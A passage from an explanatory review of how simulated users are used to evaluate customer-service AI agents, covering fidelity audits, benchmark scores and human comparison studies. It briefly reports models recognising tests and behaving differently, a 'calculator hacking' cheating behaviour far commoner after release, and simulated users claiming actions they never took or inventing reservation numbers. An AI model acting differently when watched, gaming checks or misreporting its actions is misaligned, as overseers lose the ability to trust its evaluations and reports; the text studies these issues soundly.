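Logs contain only people who chose the product. Software estimates that 72% of the users behind RealUserSim's profiles are under 35 and 57% have a bachelor's degree. These estimates are unreliable. When the researchers checked inferred ages against what users had said about themselves, 56% were right. Two-thirds of these users contributed a single conversation, which is little evidence for a profile. UserSWE's frequencies all come from one company's coding assistant. A retired librarian who is afraid of restarting her phone probably appears in neither collection. A company that tests an agent for its own customers can avoid much of this mismatch by using its own records, as Orange did, although customers who gave up on the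 chat service will still be missing.

The people in the logs were also reacting to the assistants of their day. Suh and colleagues trained their learned user on WildChat messages from April 2023 to May 2024, when the assistant was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. To test whether this mattered, they built a second learned user from later conversations with other models and used it only for testing. The assistant trained with the first learned user still scored highest, at 82.8 against 76.8 for the runner-up. The age of the logs doesn't seem to have harmed the training, at least for ordinary chat.

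For benchmarks like τ-bench, the most serious objection is that small trained models follow a brief poorly. UserLM-8b was trained on vague one-line goals and on texts of at most 2,048 tokens, so its training covered neither briefs full of conditions nor long conversations. Even for the short mathematics and programming tasks, Naous and colleagues had to add rules to filter out noise from the small model. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared simulated users with human ones on τ²-bench and measured the share of failed conversations that were the user's fault. With UserLM-8b, that share differed by 54 percentage points from the human figure, compared with 14 for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. RealUserSim's profiles also widened the gap for each of the three models that played the user.

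Results from Orange complicate the objection a little, because real customers scored about as low as the trained Qwen model for keeping to their role descriptions. gpt-4o-mini rated the real customers 4.15, the Qwen model 4.12 and itself 4.82. It had also written the descriptions, so it may have favored its own work. People don't behave exactly like a summary of themselves, so some departure from the description may be realistic, but a benchmark that accepts only one final database can't allow for it. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method may be a reasonable compromise. It learns people's manner from records, turns it into written commands and has an ordinary model follow the brief. This method kept the gap between 6 and 13 points.

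Some developers use records without simulating a user because they worry that a model may recognize an artificial conversation as a test and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, they found that models showed awareness of being tested about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. When the frequency of a misbehavior later changed by at least half, the method had predicted the direction of the change in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

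The recorded users had been talking to an older model, but this caused less error than the difficulty of reproducing the tools. The largest error was for calculator hacking, a kind of cheating that was 21 times as common after release as predicted. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Researchers without access to private logs can start from WildChat instead, but the predictions are weaker. The method can estimate how often a model misbehaves at a given point in a conversation, but it can't measure whether an agent would have finished the user's task, because the recorded user never answers the new reply.

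## Whether simulated users follow their instructions, and what this does to scores

A benchmark's answer key is based on the simulated user following the brief, so a good agent can lose its reward if the simulator playing Mei Davis doesn't follow the rule in her brief.

Fidelity to the brief is different from resemblance to real people. If Mei types her zip code before the agent asks for it, she breaks τ²-Bench's standard instructions to customers, although many real shoppers would do the same. If she follows every instruction but writes in tidy paragraphs, she is faithful to the brief but not very lifelike. Fidelity is easier to check because it requires only the brief and the transcript, not human users for comparison.

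### What people find when they read the conversations

Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The annotators compared every customer message with the general guidelines, the brief and any tool results, and called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete. *PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a GPT-4o customer in 50 of τ-bench's airline conversations. For *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the banking tasks of τ³-bench, two annotators labeled 194 conversations with a GPT-5.2 customer.

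| Audit | Domain | Conversations | Any error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Barres and colleagues | Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Barres and colleagues | Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Airline | 50 | 22% | – |
| Shi and colleagues | Banking | 194 | – | 2% |

Some of these errors make it impossible for the agent to succeed. In one retail conversation, the agent asks the customer to confirm a change to an order. The customer confirms it and sends the stop signal in the same message, so the agent never gets a turn to make the change. Other errors mislead the agent. According to his instructions, one airline customer doesn't remember his reservation number. He says so at first, but when the agent insists, he claims to remember it and makes up several numbers.

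Telecom's 6% comes from three critical errors in 50 conversations, compared with six in 50 for retail. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this wide would appear about half the time. The gap in total errors, 8 against 20, is too large to be due to chance. But 11 of the 20 retail errors broke rules about the structure of the conversation, such as the rule against combining a tool call with a message, and such errors are usually harmless. Excluding errors of this kind, retail's total error rate falls to 18%, close to telecom's 16%, and airline's falls to 28%.

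The banking result looks like progress, with four critical errors in 194 conversations. GPT-5.2 is a newer model, and the banking briefs contain explicit conditional rules. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. However, Shi and colleagues don't report how many errors didn't block the task, and those errors are more common.

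### One score for the whole brief

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, automated this kind of audit for 375 tasks: 114 each in telecom and retail, 50 in airline and 97 in banking. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 writes four to eight pass-or-fail criteria for the customer's behavior, and each criterion has to quote the passage it rests on. GPT-5.6-Sol reviews the criteria. Opus then grades the conversations without knowing which model played the customer. If conversation i has m criteria, c_i1 to c_im, its mark is

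f_i = 𝟙(c_i1 passes) × … × 𝟙(c_im passes),

and the User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the average of f_i over all N conversations:

UFS = (f_1 + … + f_N) / N.

The score is therefore the share of conversations in which the customer met every criterion. A task has 5.7 criteria on average, so a customer who met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 75%.

Seven models each played all 375 customers once, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Mean reward and overall fidelity in the table are unweighted averages across the four domains.

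| Simulated user | Mean reward | Fidelity, overall | Telecom | Airline | Retail | Banking | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 86.4% | 71.1% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 87.6% | 5.6¢ |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 84.5% | 78.1% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 83.5% | 1.8¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 77.8% | 47.4% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 18.4¢ |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 75.9% | 58.8% | 80.0% | 86.8% | 78.1% | 1.5¢ |
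| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 75.2% | 73.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% | 75.3% | 0.6¢ |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 61.2% | 25.4% | 68.0% | 64.6% | 86.6% | 2.5¢ |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 59.9% | 32.5% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 77.3% | 1.4¢ |

The same agent's mean reward ranges from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model plays the customer. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini halves this range from 15.2 points to 7.6, which is still larger than the gap between many agents on a leaderboard.

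Reward is a poor measure of whether simulated users followed their instructions. The agent did better with Qwen3.6-35B as the user than with Gemma-31B, even though Qwen broke its instructions in almost four conversations out of ten and Gemma in fewer than two. The simulated user broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. The domain figures imply that about two-thirds of these were telecom conversations. Across the other three domains combined, it happened in roughly 13% of successful conversations.

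### Customers who say too much too soon

The most common breach was premature disclosure, in which the customer gives information before the agent asks for it. One telecom customer, played by Qwen3.6-35B, gave his name and phone number in his first message. Others anticipated the diagnosis or recited most of their brief.

Jain and Sandhu counted 480 cases of premature disclosure and 134 of goal deviation, in which the customer stops too early, abandons the goal or accepts something the brief forbids. They compared the agent's success rate with and without each kind of failure, separately for each user model and domain. The success rate was 51.5 points lower on average when the customer deviated from the goal. It was 4.3 points lower on average when the customer disclosed information prematurely, though the median difference was a gain of 3.3 points.

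So the reward changes a lot with a rare fault and hardly at all with the usual one. However, disclosure does change what the agent has to do. In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer had disclosed too much, and the direction was the same for all seven user models. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since customers may be more likely to disclose everything at once when there is little to say. Running the same tasks with disclosure switched on and off would show how much.

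How much this matters depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. If a developer wants to know whether an agent can file the right return, it is a minor flaw that Mei gives her zip code early. It is a bigger flaw if the developer wants to know whether the agent can find out what it needs, because Mei has supplied some of that information without being asked. The flaw is also more serious in training, because an agent that practices with talkative customers earns full reward without learning to ask. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that simulated users give more information up front than people do on the same τ-bench tasks, so in this respect they fall short on both fidelity and likeness.

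Zheng and colleagues used open models of 8 to 235 billion parameters as customers and found an even higher rate of successes in which the customer broke its instructions. They checked each conversation against 12 criteria covering facts, constraints, goals and format. With five existing ways of running the customer, between 48.1% and 60.6% of the agent's successes included at least one violation. With their own method, in which the customer keeps an explicit list of its remaining goals, the rate was 33.6%. On retail tasks, the most common fault was again breaking a constraint, which includes leaking information and accepting a forbidden option. This happened in 39% to 47% of conversations with the existing methods and in 21.7% with the list.

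They suggest a stricter test that counts only conversations in which the customer met every criterion. This removes lucky successes as well as failures that followed a customer's mistake. But a confusing agent probably causes more customer mistakes, so the test would discard some of that agent's worst conversations. Rerunning the discarded conversations and reporting how many each agent had would reveal this.

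### Did the phone help?

All seven models in Jain and Sandhu's test had their lowest fidelity in telecom, though for GPT-4.1-mini the margin was negligible (73.7% against 74.0% for airline). This was the case even though Barres and colleagues built telecom around giving simulated customers tools, which they concluded from their audit makes the customers more reliable. Telecom tasks don't have more criteria than the others, so the number of criteria doesn't explain the lower fidelity.

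Much of the contradiction comes from differences in what each audit counted. In all eight telecom errors in the hand audit, the customer declared a transfer to another agent before the agent had called the transfer tool. The annotators recorded no premature disclosure in telecom, although the guidelines already forbade it. They may have been more lenient than Opus. The τ²-Bench paper prints a conversation in which the agent asks John Smith for a phone number, a customer ID, or a name with a date of birth. John gives his phone number and adds his name. Most readers would let that pass, but a strict grader might count the name as premature disclosure.

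The tools address invented facts about the phone, but they don't stop a customer from introducing himself too early. They may even give him more to volunteer, because he can report things the agent hasn't asked about yet. GPT-5.5 still solved between 83% and 97% of the telecom tasks with every user model, which fits the low rate of critical errors in the hand audit. The tools seem to keep the task solvable even when the customer departs from the script.

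How often simulated users break the brief also depends on the model. The hand audit covered only GPT-4.1. Under the stricter rubric, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini broke the brief in 26% of telecom conversations, not far from 16%, but Qwen3.6-35B did so in 75%. A conclusion about tools that is based on one model that usually follows the brief may not hold for others.

Simulated users sometimes invent things even when they have a phone. Gemma-26B told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode, but it never called the tool, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. In another conversation, it said a picture message had gone through, although the last check had shown a failure. These faults are worse than a premature introduction, but an all-or-nothing score counts them the same. Without the disclosure criteria, Gemma-26B falls from fourth place to last and Qwen3.6-35B rises from sixth to third.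 A developer choosing a simulated user should therefore look at the kinds of failure as well as the total score.

### How reliable are the graders?

Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them, so a misreading of the brief could go unnoticed at both stages. One person did the human check, which covered ten tasks and 50 further criteria and judgments. For telecom, Jain and Sandhu could also compare the customer's tool calls with the ones the solution required, without using a language model. The customer missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of those Opus judged every criterion met. Counting the missed actions would lower the telecom scores by one to seven points without changing the ranking.

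Other graders have similar trouble. Kim and colleagues report that a language-model judge missed many of the failures they found by hand. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement between their judge, Qwen3-MoE-235B, and five human experts on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 overall but only 0.50 for conditional instructions, where agreement among the experts was 0.46. Conditional instructions, such as Mei's rule for choosing between the return and the exchange, often determine which outcome is correct.

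Running each task only once also makes the scores noisy. With 375 tasks, chance alone would be expected to produce a gap about as large as Gemini 3.5 Flash's 1.9-point lead over Gemma-31B in overall fidelity. The evidence is even weaker for the paper's most striking statistic, that across user models, fidelity correlates with the average number of agent turns at r = 0.955, while reward correlates with it at only 0.594. Each correlation is based on seven data points, and the second could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to very strongly positive. The first is also partly built in, because premature disclosure both lowers fidelity and shortens conversations.

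A fidelity score can also miss a fault. Zhou and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users that replay real sessions with agents that build things like web apps and games. They checked whether four earlier scoring methods, not including UserProxyBench, gave the faulty users lower scores. Two methods detected six of the faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed a user instructed to favor a particular agent, although this instruction changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some combined scores went up when users approved broken work. Their own method detected all ten faults, but they also designed the faults, so the method needs to be tested on faults that someone else has chosen.

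### Choosing and paying for a simulated user

The easiest remedy is to use the same model to play the user in every evaluation and publish its name, because changing it can change agents' scores. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, tested four agents on τ²-Bench with three versions of Claude Sonnet as the customer and kept everything else the same. On retail tasks, the agent GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% with Sonnet 4 and 80.7% with Sonnet 5. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that scores varied less across user models, by up to nine points.

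Developers nevertheless compare scores obtained with different models playing the customer. *Rufus-Air* compares its own scores with published ones from Artificial Analysis, which used Qwen3-235B as the customer, and from NVIDIA and Solar Open, whose reports don't name the customer model. A ten-point gap between two such scores could come entirely from the difference in customer model.

Every agent scored highest in every domain when Sonnet 5 played the customer. Sonnet 5 may follow the brief better than the older versions, or it may reveal more to the agent. The reward doesn't show which explanation is right, which is the best reason to score the user separately. UserProxyBench tested only one agent, so it can't show whether changing the user alters the ranking of agents. In *Rufus-Air* the rankings varied less than the scores. The four agents ranked in the same order on telecom with all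 three customers, and the same agent always led on retail, though once by only 0.2 points. On airline tasks a different agent led with one of the customers, but only by half a point.

It therefore makes sense to test agents with similar scores against several simulated users and publish each result. A lead that holds across simulated users deserves more confidence than one that appears with only one. An average over several simulated users would be less useful because they can share a fault. For example, all seven of Jain and Sandhu's simulated users disclosed information prematurely.

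Another remedy is to give the user less to do. In the multi-turn tasks of *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errands across 35 simulated online services, the user does little except answer the agent's questions. Human reviewers found no breach of the guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations. Gemini 3.5 Flash played the user. When the same model had to play a full customer role, it followed its instructions in 71% to 94% of conversations, depending on the domain. The graders differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The users that Chen and colleagues built for AppWorld-UL had a similarly narrow role and were also reliable. But a user like this can't test how an agent handles a customer who changes her mind or objects to a proposal.

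Cost is rarely a good reason to accept a careless user in an evaluation. When GPT-4.1 played both parts in τ²-Bench, the customer cost 5.9 cents per task and the agent 8.6 cents, so the customer accounted for about two-fifths of the bill. Jain and Sandhu suggest setting a minimum fidelity q and choosing the cheapest model that reaches it:

U*(q) = the user model U with the lowest cost C(U), among those with UFS(U) ≥ q.

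A minimum of 84% selects Gemma-31B, and a minimum of 86% selects Gemini 3.5 Flash, which costs 3.2 times as much. Four runs of all 375 tasks would cost about $26 with Gemma-31B, $84 with Gemini, and $276 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is less faithful than either. These costs are too small to matter for most evaluations, but they matter more in training, where 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $1,100 with Gemma-31B and $3,600 with Gemini.

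A small specialized model could reduce the cost further. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to keep the list of goals and write the customer's messages. On their composite fidelity score, it reached 85.8% on retail tasks, compared with 73.1% for a 235-billion-parameter model given τ²-Bench's ordinary instructions. On airline tasks, which weren't part of its training, it scored 80.7%, compared with 75.1% for the larger model. Because the training rewarded much the same behavior that the score measures, an independent audit by people would be a better test of whether the small model simulates the customer more faithfully.

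## Whether results with simulated users hold for people

A simulated Mei Davis who follows every instruction could still mislead a developer. She confirms each step promptly and keeps track of her errand, while a real person might misread the agent's question or forget part of what she came for. Doing well with the simulation shows that an agent can serve that kind of customer, but a developer would ideally let real shoppers use it before claiming that it can serve them.

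Testing with people is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people $20 an hour to work with nine AI assistants on mathematics problems and documents. The 909 conversations took more than 20 minutes each and cost about $10,000 in total. A conversation with a person cost $5.33 or $6.50, depending on the task, compared with 9 or 10 cents for one with their best simulated users.

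People also disagree with each other. Among pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 41.9% gave the conversation ratings that differed by more than one point out of ten. Small human tests are therefore noisy. If one agent succeeds with 60% of customers and another with 55%, a developer would need about 780 conversations with each agent before that gap equaled two standard errors. At the prices above, those conversations would cost more than $8,000.

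Two studies from early 2026 tested how much a developer loses by using simulated users instead of people. Both replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people and kept the benchmark's automatic reward.

### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

For *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026), Seshadri and colleagues ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. About 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

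The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with US participants. To compare this with the simulated runs, the researchers calculated a calibration error:

ECE = Σ w_i × |s_i(people) − s_i(simulated)|,

where s_i is the agent's success rate on tasks at difficulty level i, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. An invented example with three levels shows how it works:

| Level | Share of conversations | Success, simulated | Success, people | Gap × share |
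|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 25% | 0% | 30% | 7.5 |
| Medium | 25% | 60% | 40% | 5.0 |
| Easy | 50% | 100% | 80% | 10.0 |

The calibration error is 22.5 points, but the overall success rates differ by only 7.5 points, at 65% with simulated users and 57.5% with people. The agent did better with people on hard tasks and worse on the rest, so these differences partly cancel out in the overall rates but not in the calibration error, which counts both.

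It was 15.1 points for the US participants. With people, agents succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks they had never completed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks they had completed in three of five simulated runs. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

The conclusion about the hardest tasks is weaker than it looks, because the simulated runs also defined which tasks were hard. A task with no successes in five simulated runs can't have a lower success rate with people. Some of these tasks probably failed every run by chance, since a task with a 30% chance of success fails five times in a row about 17% of the time. If the tasks' chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, those with no successes would succeed about 14% of the time in new runs with the same simulated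 customer, and those with five successes would succeed about 86% of the time. This effect alone would produce a calibration error of about 8.6 points, even if the simulated customer behaved exactly like a person. The effect is smaller if most tasks are either very easy or very hard, as GPT-4o's earlier results on τ-bench suggest.

So luck explains part of the 30.8%, but probably not all of it. Luck hardly affects the tasks with three successes, whose expected success rate in new runs is about 57%. The drop to 39.0% with people is therefore the better evidence of a real difference, although it is based on three tasks.

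The 4.8-point difference between the average success rate in simulation and the US participants' average doesn't show how much simulation overstates an agent's success rate on the whole benchmark. The simulated average was 50.0% only because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks from each level.

### Which people

The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with US participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and in 39.4% with those who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Chance in the simulated runs can't explain the gap in success, because the success rates with people don't depend on the simulation and both groups did tasks from the same pool. The gap remained clear after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). It was largest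 among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age range mostly spoke African American Vernacular English.

The reason is less clear. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item (in 39.0% of conversations, against 25.2% for the other group). But all the participants in this group were Black and all those in the other were White, so something other than dialect could explain the gap. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success ranged only from 43.5% to 46.2% in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

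A single simulated customer can't match all these groups at once. Seshadri and colleagues tried to adapt it by adding a typical first name and a city, such as "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India." This reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyans and made almost no difference for Nigerians. A company therefore can't assume that adding a name and a city will make a simulated customer represent its own customers.

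### Thirty-one simulated users and 451 people

A team at Carnegie Mellon University released *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* in March 2026 and later revised it. The team had three people each play the customer in all 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models playing the customer.

They compared the simulated users with people through an index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores. Four concern the user's messages: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, how the user asks for and offers clarification, and reactions when something goes wrong. Each combines several simple measurements, such as the share of messages that contain "please" or "thanks". For a measurement with value M for the model and H for people, the score is

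100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 47.6. The fifth part is 100 minus the calibration error. The sixth measures how closely a language model's answers to a satisfaction survey match those of the people who had the conversation.

| Customer | Communication style | Information | Calibration error | Index |
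|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 8.1 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM | 30.1 | 19.5 | 19.2 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 13 points below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two models trained to imitate users, UserLM-8B and HumanLM, also did poorly.

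The index can be a bad guide for choosing a simulated customer for a benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a low index because it writes very unlike a person. Yet when it played the customer, the agent's success rates were as close to those with people as the rates with one group of people were to those with another. A developer who mainly wants an accurate success rate should look at the calibration error separately, as the researchers recommend.

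The agent succeeded in 63.6% of episodes with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of episodes. The researchers describe simulation as an "easy mode" in which customers give complete information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely get angry. In one task, a person returning an air purifier identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273", wasn't sure which order it was in, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and finished in three turns.

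This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. People could also lower the success rate by making more mistakes in following their instructions. The four models trained to simulate users or talk like people produced success rates below 63.6%, which the researchers attribute to poor instruction-following, not realism. A lower success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user is realistic.

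### Where the two studies agree

GPT-4o played the customer in both studies, with a calibration error of 15.1 in the first and 9.6 in the second. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. In the second study, the Carnegie Mellon team defined a task's difficulty as its average success rate across all the simulated users, so a few unlucky runs could hardly change it. As a baseline, they compared one group of people with another and found a difference of 8.1 points, so GPT-4o's 9.6 is close to the best one could expect. The two studies also used different agents and selections of tasks, so their calibration errors can't be compared exactly.

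The human conversations also differed between the studies. Seshadri and colleagues removed personality from the instructions and had everyone start with the same sentence giving an email address, which left the simulated customer less opportunity to reveal too much at the beginning. The Carnegie Mellon team used GPT-5 to judge whether each participant had played the role properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. This probably removed some careless participants but may also have removed ordinary human confusion.

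Both studies found that simulated customers were much too polite and made agents look better on many of the tasks. The second study gives the better estimate of the overall effect, because it covered the whole benchmark and didn't fix the average in advance. For a GPT-5.2 agent, the most favorable simulated customers raised its score by about 14 points.

Simulated customers can mislead a developer about what to fix, even when they produce the same success rate as real ones. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty. The agent was mainly at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was at fault in 62.2%. A developer who worked only from simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's errors and might overlook how badly it recovers when a customer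 misunderstands something.

### Telling the simulated user to act more like a person

The easiest remedy would be a better prompt. The Carnegie Mellon team used their findings to write one instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tried it on 50 tasks.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
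| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words that fall in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 | 29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and spread its information out more, but it also became twice as uncertain as people. It showed less emotion despite the instruction to get frustrated. The calibration error rose by 11 points, which matters more than the fall in the index. Several improvements in style can therefore come with a worse estimate of success, though a test of one prompt on 50 tasks can't rule out that prompting could work.

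*AutoSim* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in conversational search, where people look for information by chatting. The simulated searcher averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real searchers. Prompts that asked for short messages or included real examples changed such averages, but a classifier could still distinguish simulated from real sessions. It scored at least 0.85 with every prompt, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

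Kantharuban and Mueller reused most of the Carnegie Mellon team's human conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. When GPT-5.4 Mini played an ordinary simulated customer, the agent's success rate was within 9 percentage points of that figure. PPol, a method that writes personas meant to make simulated users more realistic, made the customers much harder for a judge to distinguish from people, but the gap in success rates grew to 22 points. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method made little difference to the gap with GPT-5.4 Mini but reduced it from 21 to 12 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Making simulated users' messages more realistic evidently doesn't ensure realistic results, so a developer has to check the results directly.

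### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

So far, success has meant a reward of 1 from τ-bench's grading program. The Carnegie Mellon team also asked the participants whether the agent had completed their task, and the answers had little relation to the reward. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the episodes with a reward of 0 and in about 67% of those with a reward of 1. They considered the remaining 33% of the reward-1 episodes failed or only partly successful.

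Some of the disagreement must come from mistakes in the benchmark, because the team used the older version of τ-bench, which had the incomplete briefs and wrong reference answers that Cuadron and colleagues later documented. Some must also come from the participants. A person who has forgotten the second item in the instructions will think everything is done, and a customer who doesn't know the shop's policy can't tell that the agent has broken it.

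Refusals are a third source of disagreement. The survey let people answer that the task had failed because of a policy that the agent had clearly explained. In 81% of the episodes where they gave this answer, the agent received a reward of 1, presumably because refusing was correct. If the 33% includes these answers, some of the supposed disagreement arises because people reported that they didn't get what they asked for, while the program scored the refusal as correct. The study doesn't break the disagreements down by cause, so it's unclear whether the people or the program were usually right.

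*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with satisfaction ratings. Three people independently rated 150 τ²-bench conversations between agents and simulated customers. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the automatic check, almost the same as the 57.3% in the whole sample. One conversation that stopped in the middle of the task earned a reward of 0 and a satisfaction rating of 4.6 out of 7. An AI judge that could see the tool calls and the customer's goal did better. In a larger set where 40.2% of conversations had failed, only 20.0% of the ones it accepted had failed. The information available to a judge seems to matter a great deal, and customers see little of what an agent does to their account.

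The customer's judgment of what she wants should override the reference answer when the two differ. If Mei changes her mind and asks for the exchange, an agent that carries it out has served her well, even though it gets no reward. The same is true of an agent that provides a substitute the customer happily accepts but the reference answer doesn't allow.

A user's satisfaction shouldn't override a rule that protects someone else. A passenger who gets a refund on a nonrefundable ticket will be delighted, but the airline pays for it. A person who talks the agent out of an identity check may also be very satisfied, but the check protects the account holder, who may be somebody else. Satisfaction also can't settle a question of fact, such as whether the agent filed Mei's return.

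Both judgments are therefore worth recording for each episode. Cases where they differ are a good place to look for faulty tasks, unreasonable policies and agents that explain things badly. GPT-5.1, the model that the Carnegie Mellon team examined most closely, can't supply the customer's judgment. When it filled in the same survey, it rated the agent much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly less likely to report that the task had succeeded.

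### People who are also acting

The human participants in both τ-bench studies were also playing a role. They were paid to act as customers, following a brief shown beside the chat. None of them had a real purchase or refund at stake, so the studies compare simulated role-players with human ones. Real customers may do better in some ways because they know what they want without looking it up, but they may also be harder to serve, since a person losing her own money can get angrier or give up sooner. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62.2% of the failures with human participants to the customer, and some of these probably came from participants misreading their briefs.

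In Google's ConvApparel study, paid participants had 4,146 conversations about clothes with good and bad shopping assistants and recorded their own satisfaction and frustration. Researchers can use the contrast to check whether a simulated shopper responds to poor service as people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) reports that simulated shoppers still differed from people even when told to quit if they became too annoyed.

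Chen objects to all such studies because a role-player with an assigned goal never really decides whether to pursue it. He used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At three points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and a second model rated both the real and the simulated message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored higher than the real ones by an average of 0.09 points for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of the rated messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers.

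Part of this contrast would appear even with a perfect simulation. The model has no information about who will eventually pay, so at best it can write what a typical customer would write at that point. People who later walk away tend to be less engaged than the typical customer, so the simulation will seem too engaged when compared with them and not engaged enough when compared with buyers. But Chen's simulated customers were not less engaged than buyers, so they were too engaged overall. When he told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient, the overall error fell to a fifth of its size, while the contrast between the groups hardly changed. Chen takes this as proof that the prompt is not the only problem, but a good simulation would produce much the same pattern.

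The finding matters most for agents that try to persuade. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real customers 45%, so a developer who tested only in simulation would overrate pushy tactics. The difference between simulated and real customers is probably smaller for refund requests, because someone who asks for a refund already wants something from the shop.

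### Whether the ranking of agents survives

Many developers only need to know which of two agents is better, and a simulated user that inflates both agents' success rates equally would still rank them correctly. Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulated users rank agents correctly, because each had people talk to only one agent. The Carnegie Mellon team repeated part of the simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and got nearly the same ranking, but it was a ranking of simulated users rather than agents, and the test involved no new human conversations. Kantharuban and Mueller say that human studies with several agents are still needed.

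The closest evidence comes from other tasks, mathematics tutoring and writing. Dou and colleagues compared the ratings of nine assistants from conversations with people and with simulated users. They split each assistant's results by difficulty or type of document, giving 27 groups, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.61 in tutoring and 0.55 in writing for an ordinary simulated user. Giving it a profile of the person it was imitating raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, whereas general advice to act human had not helped.

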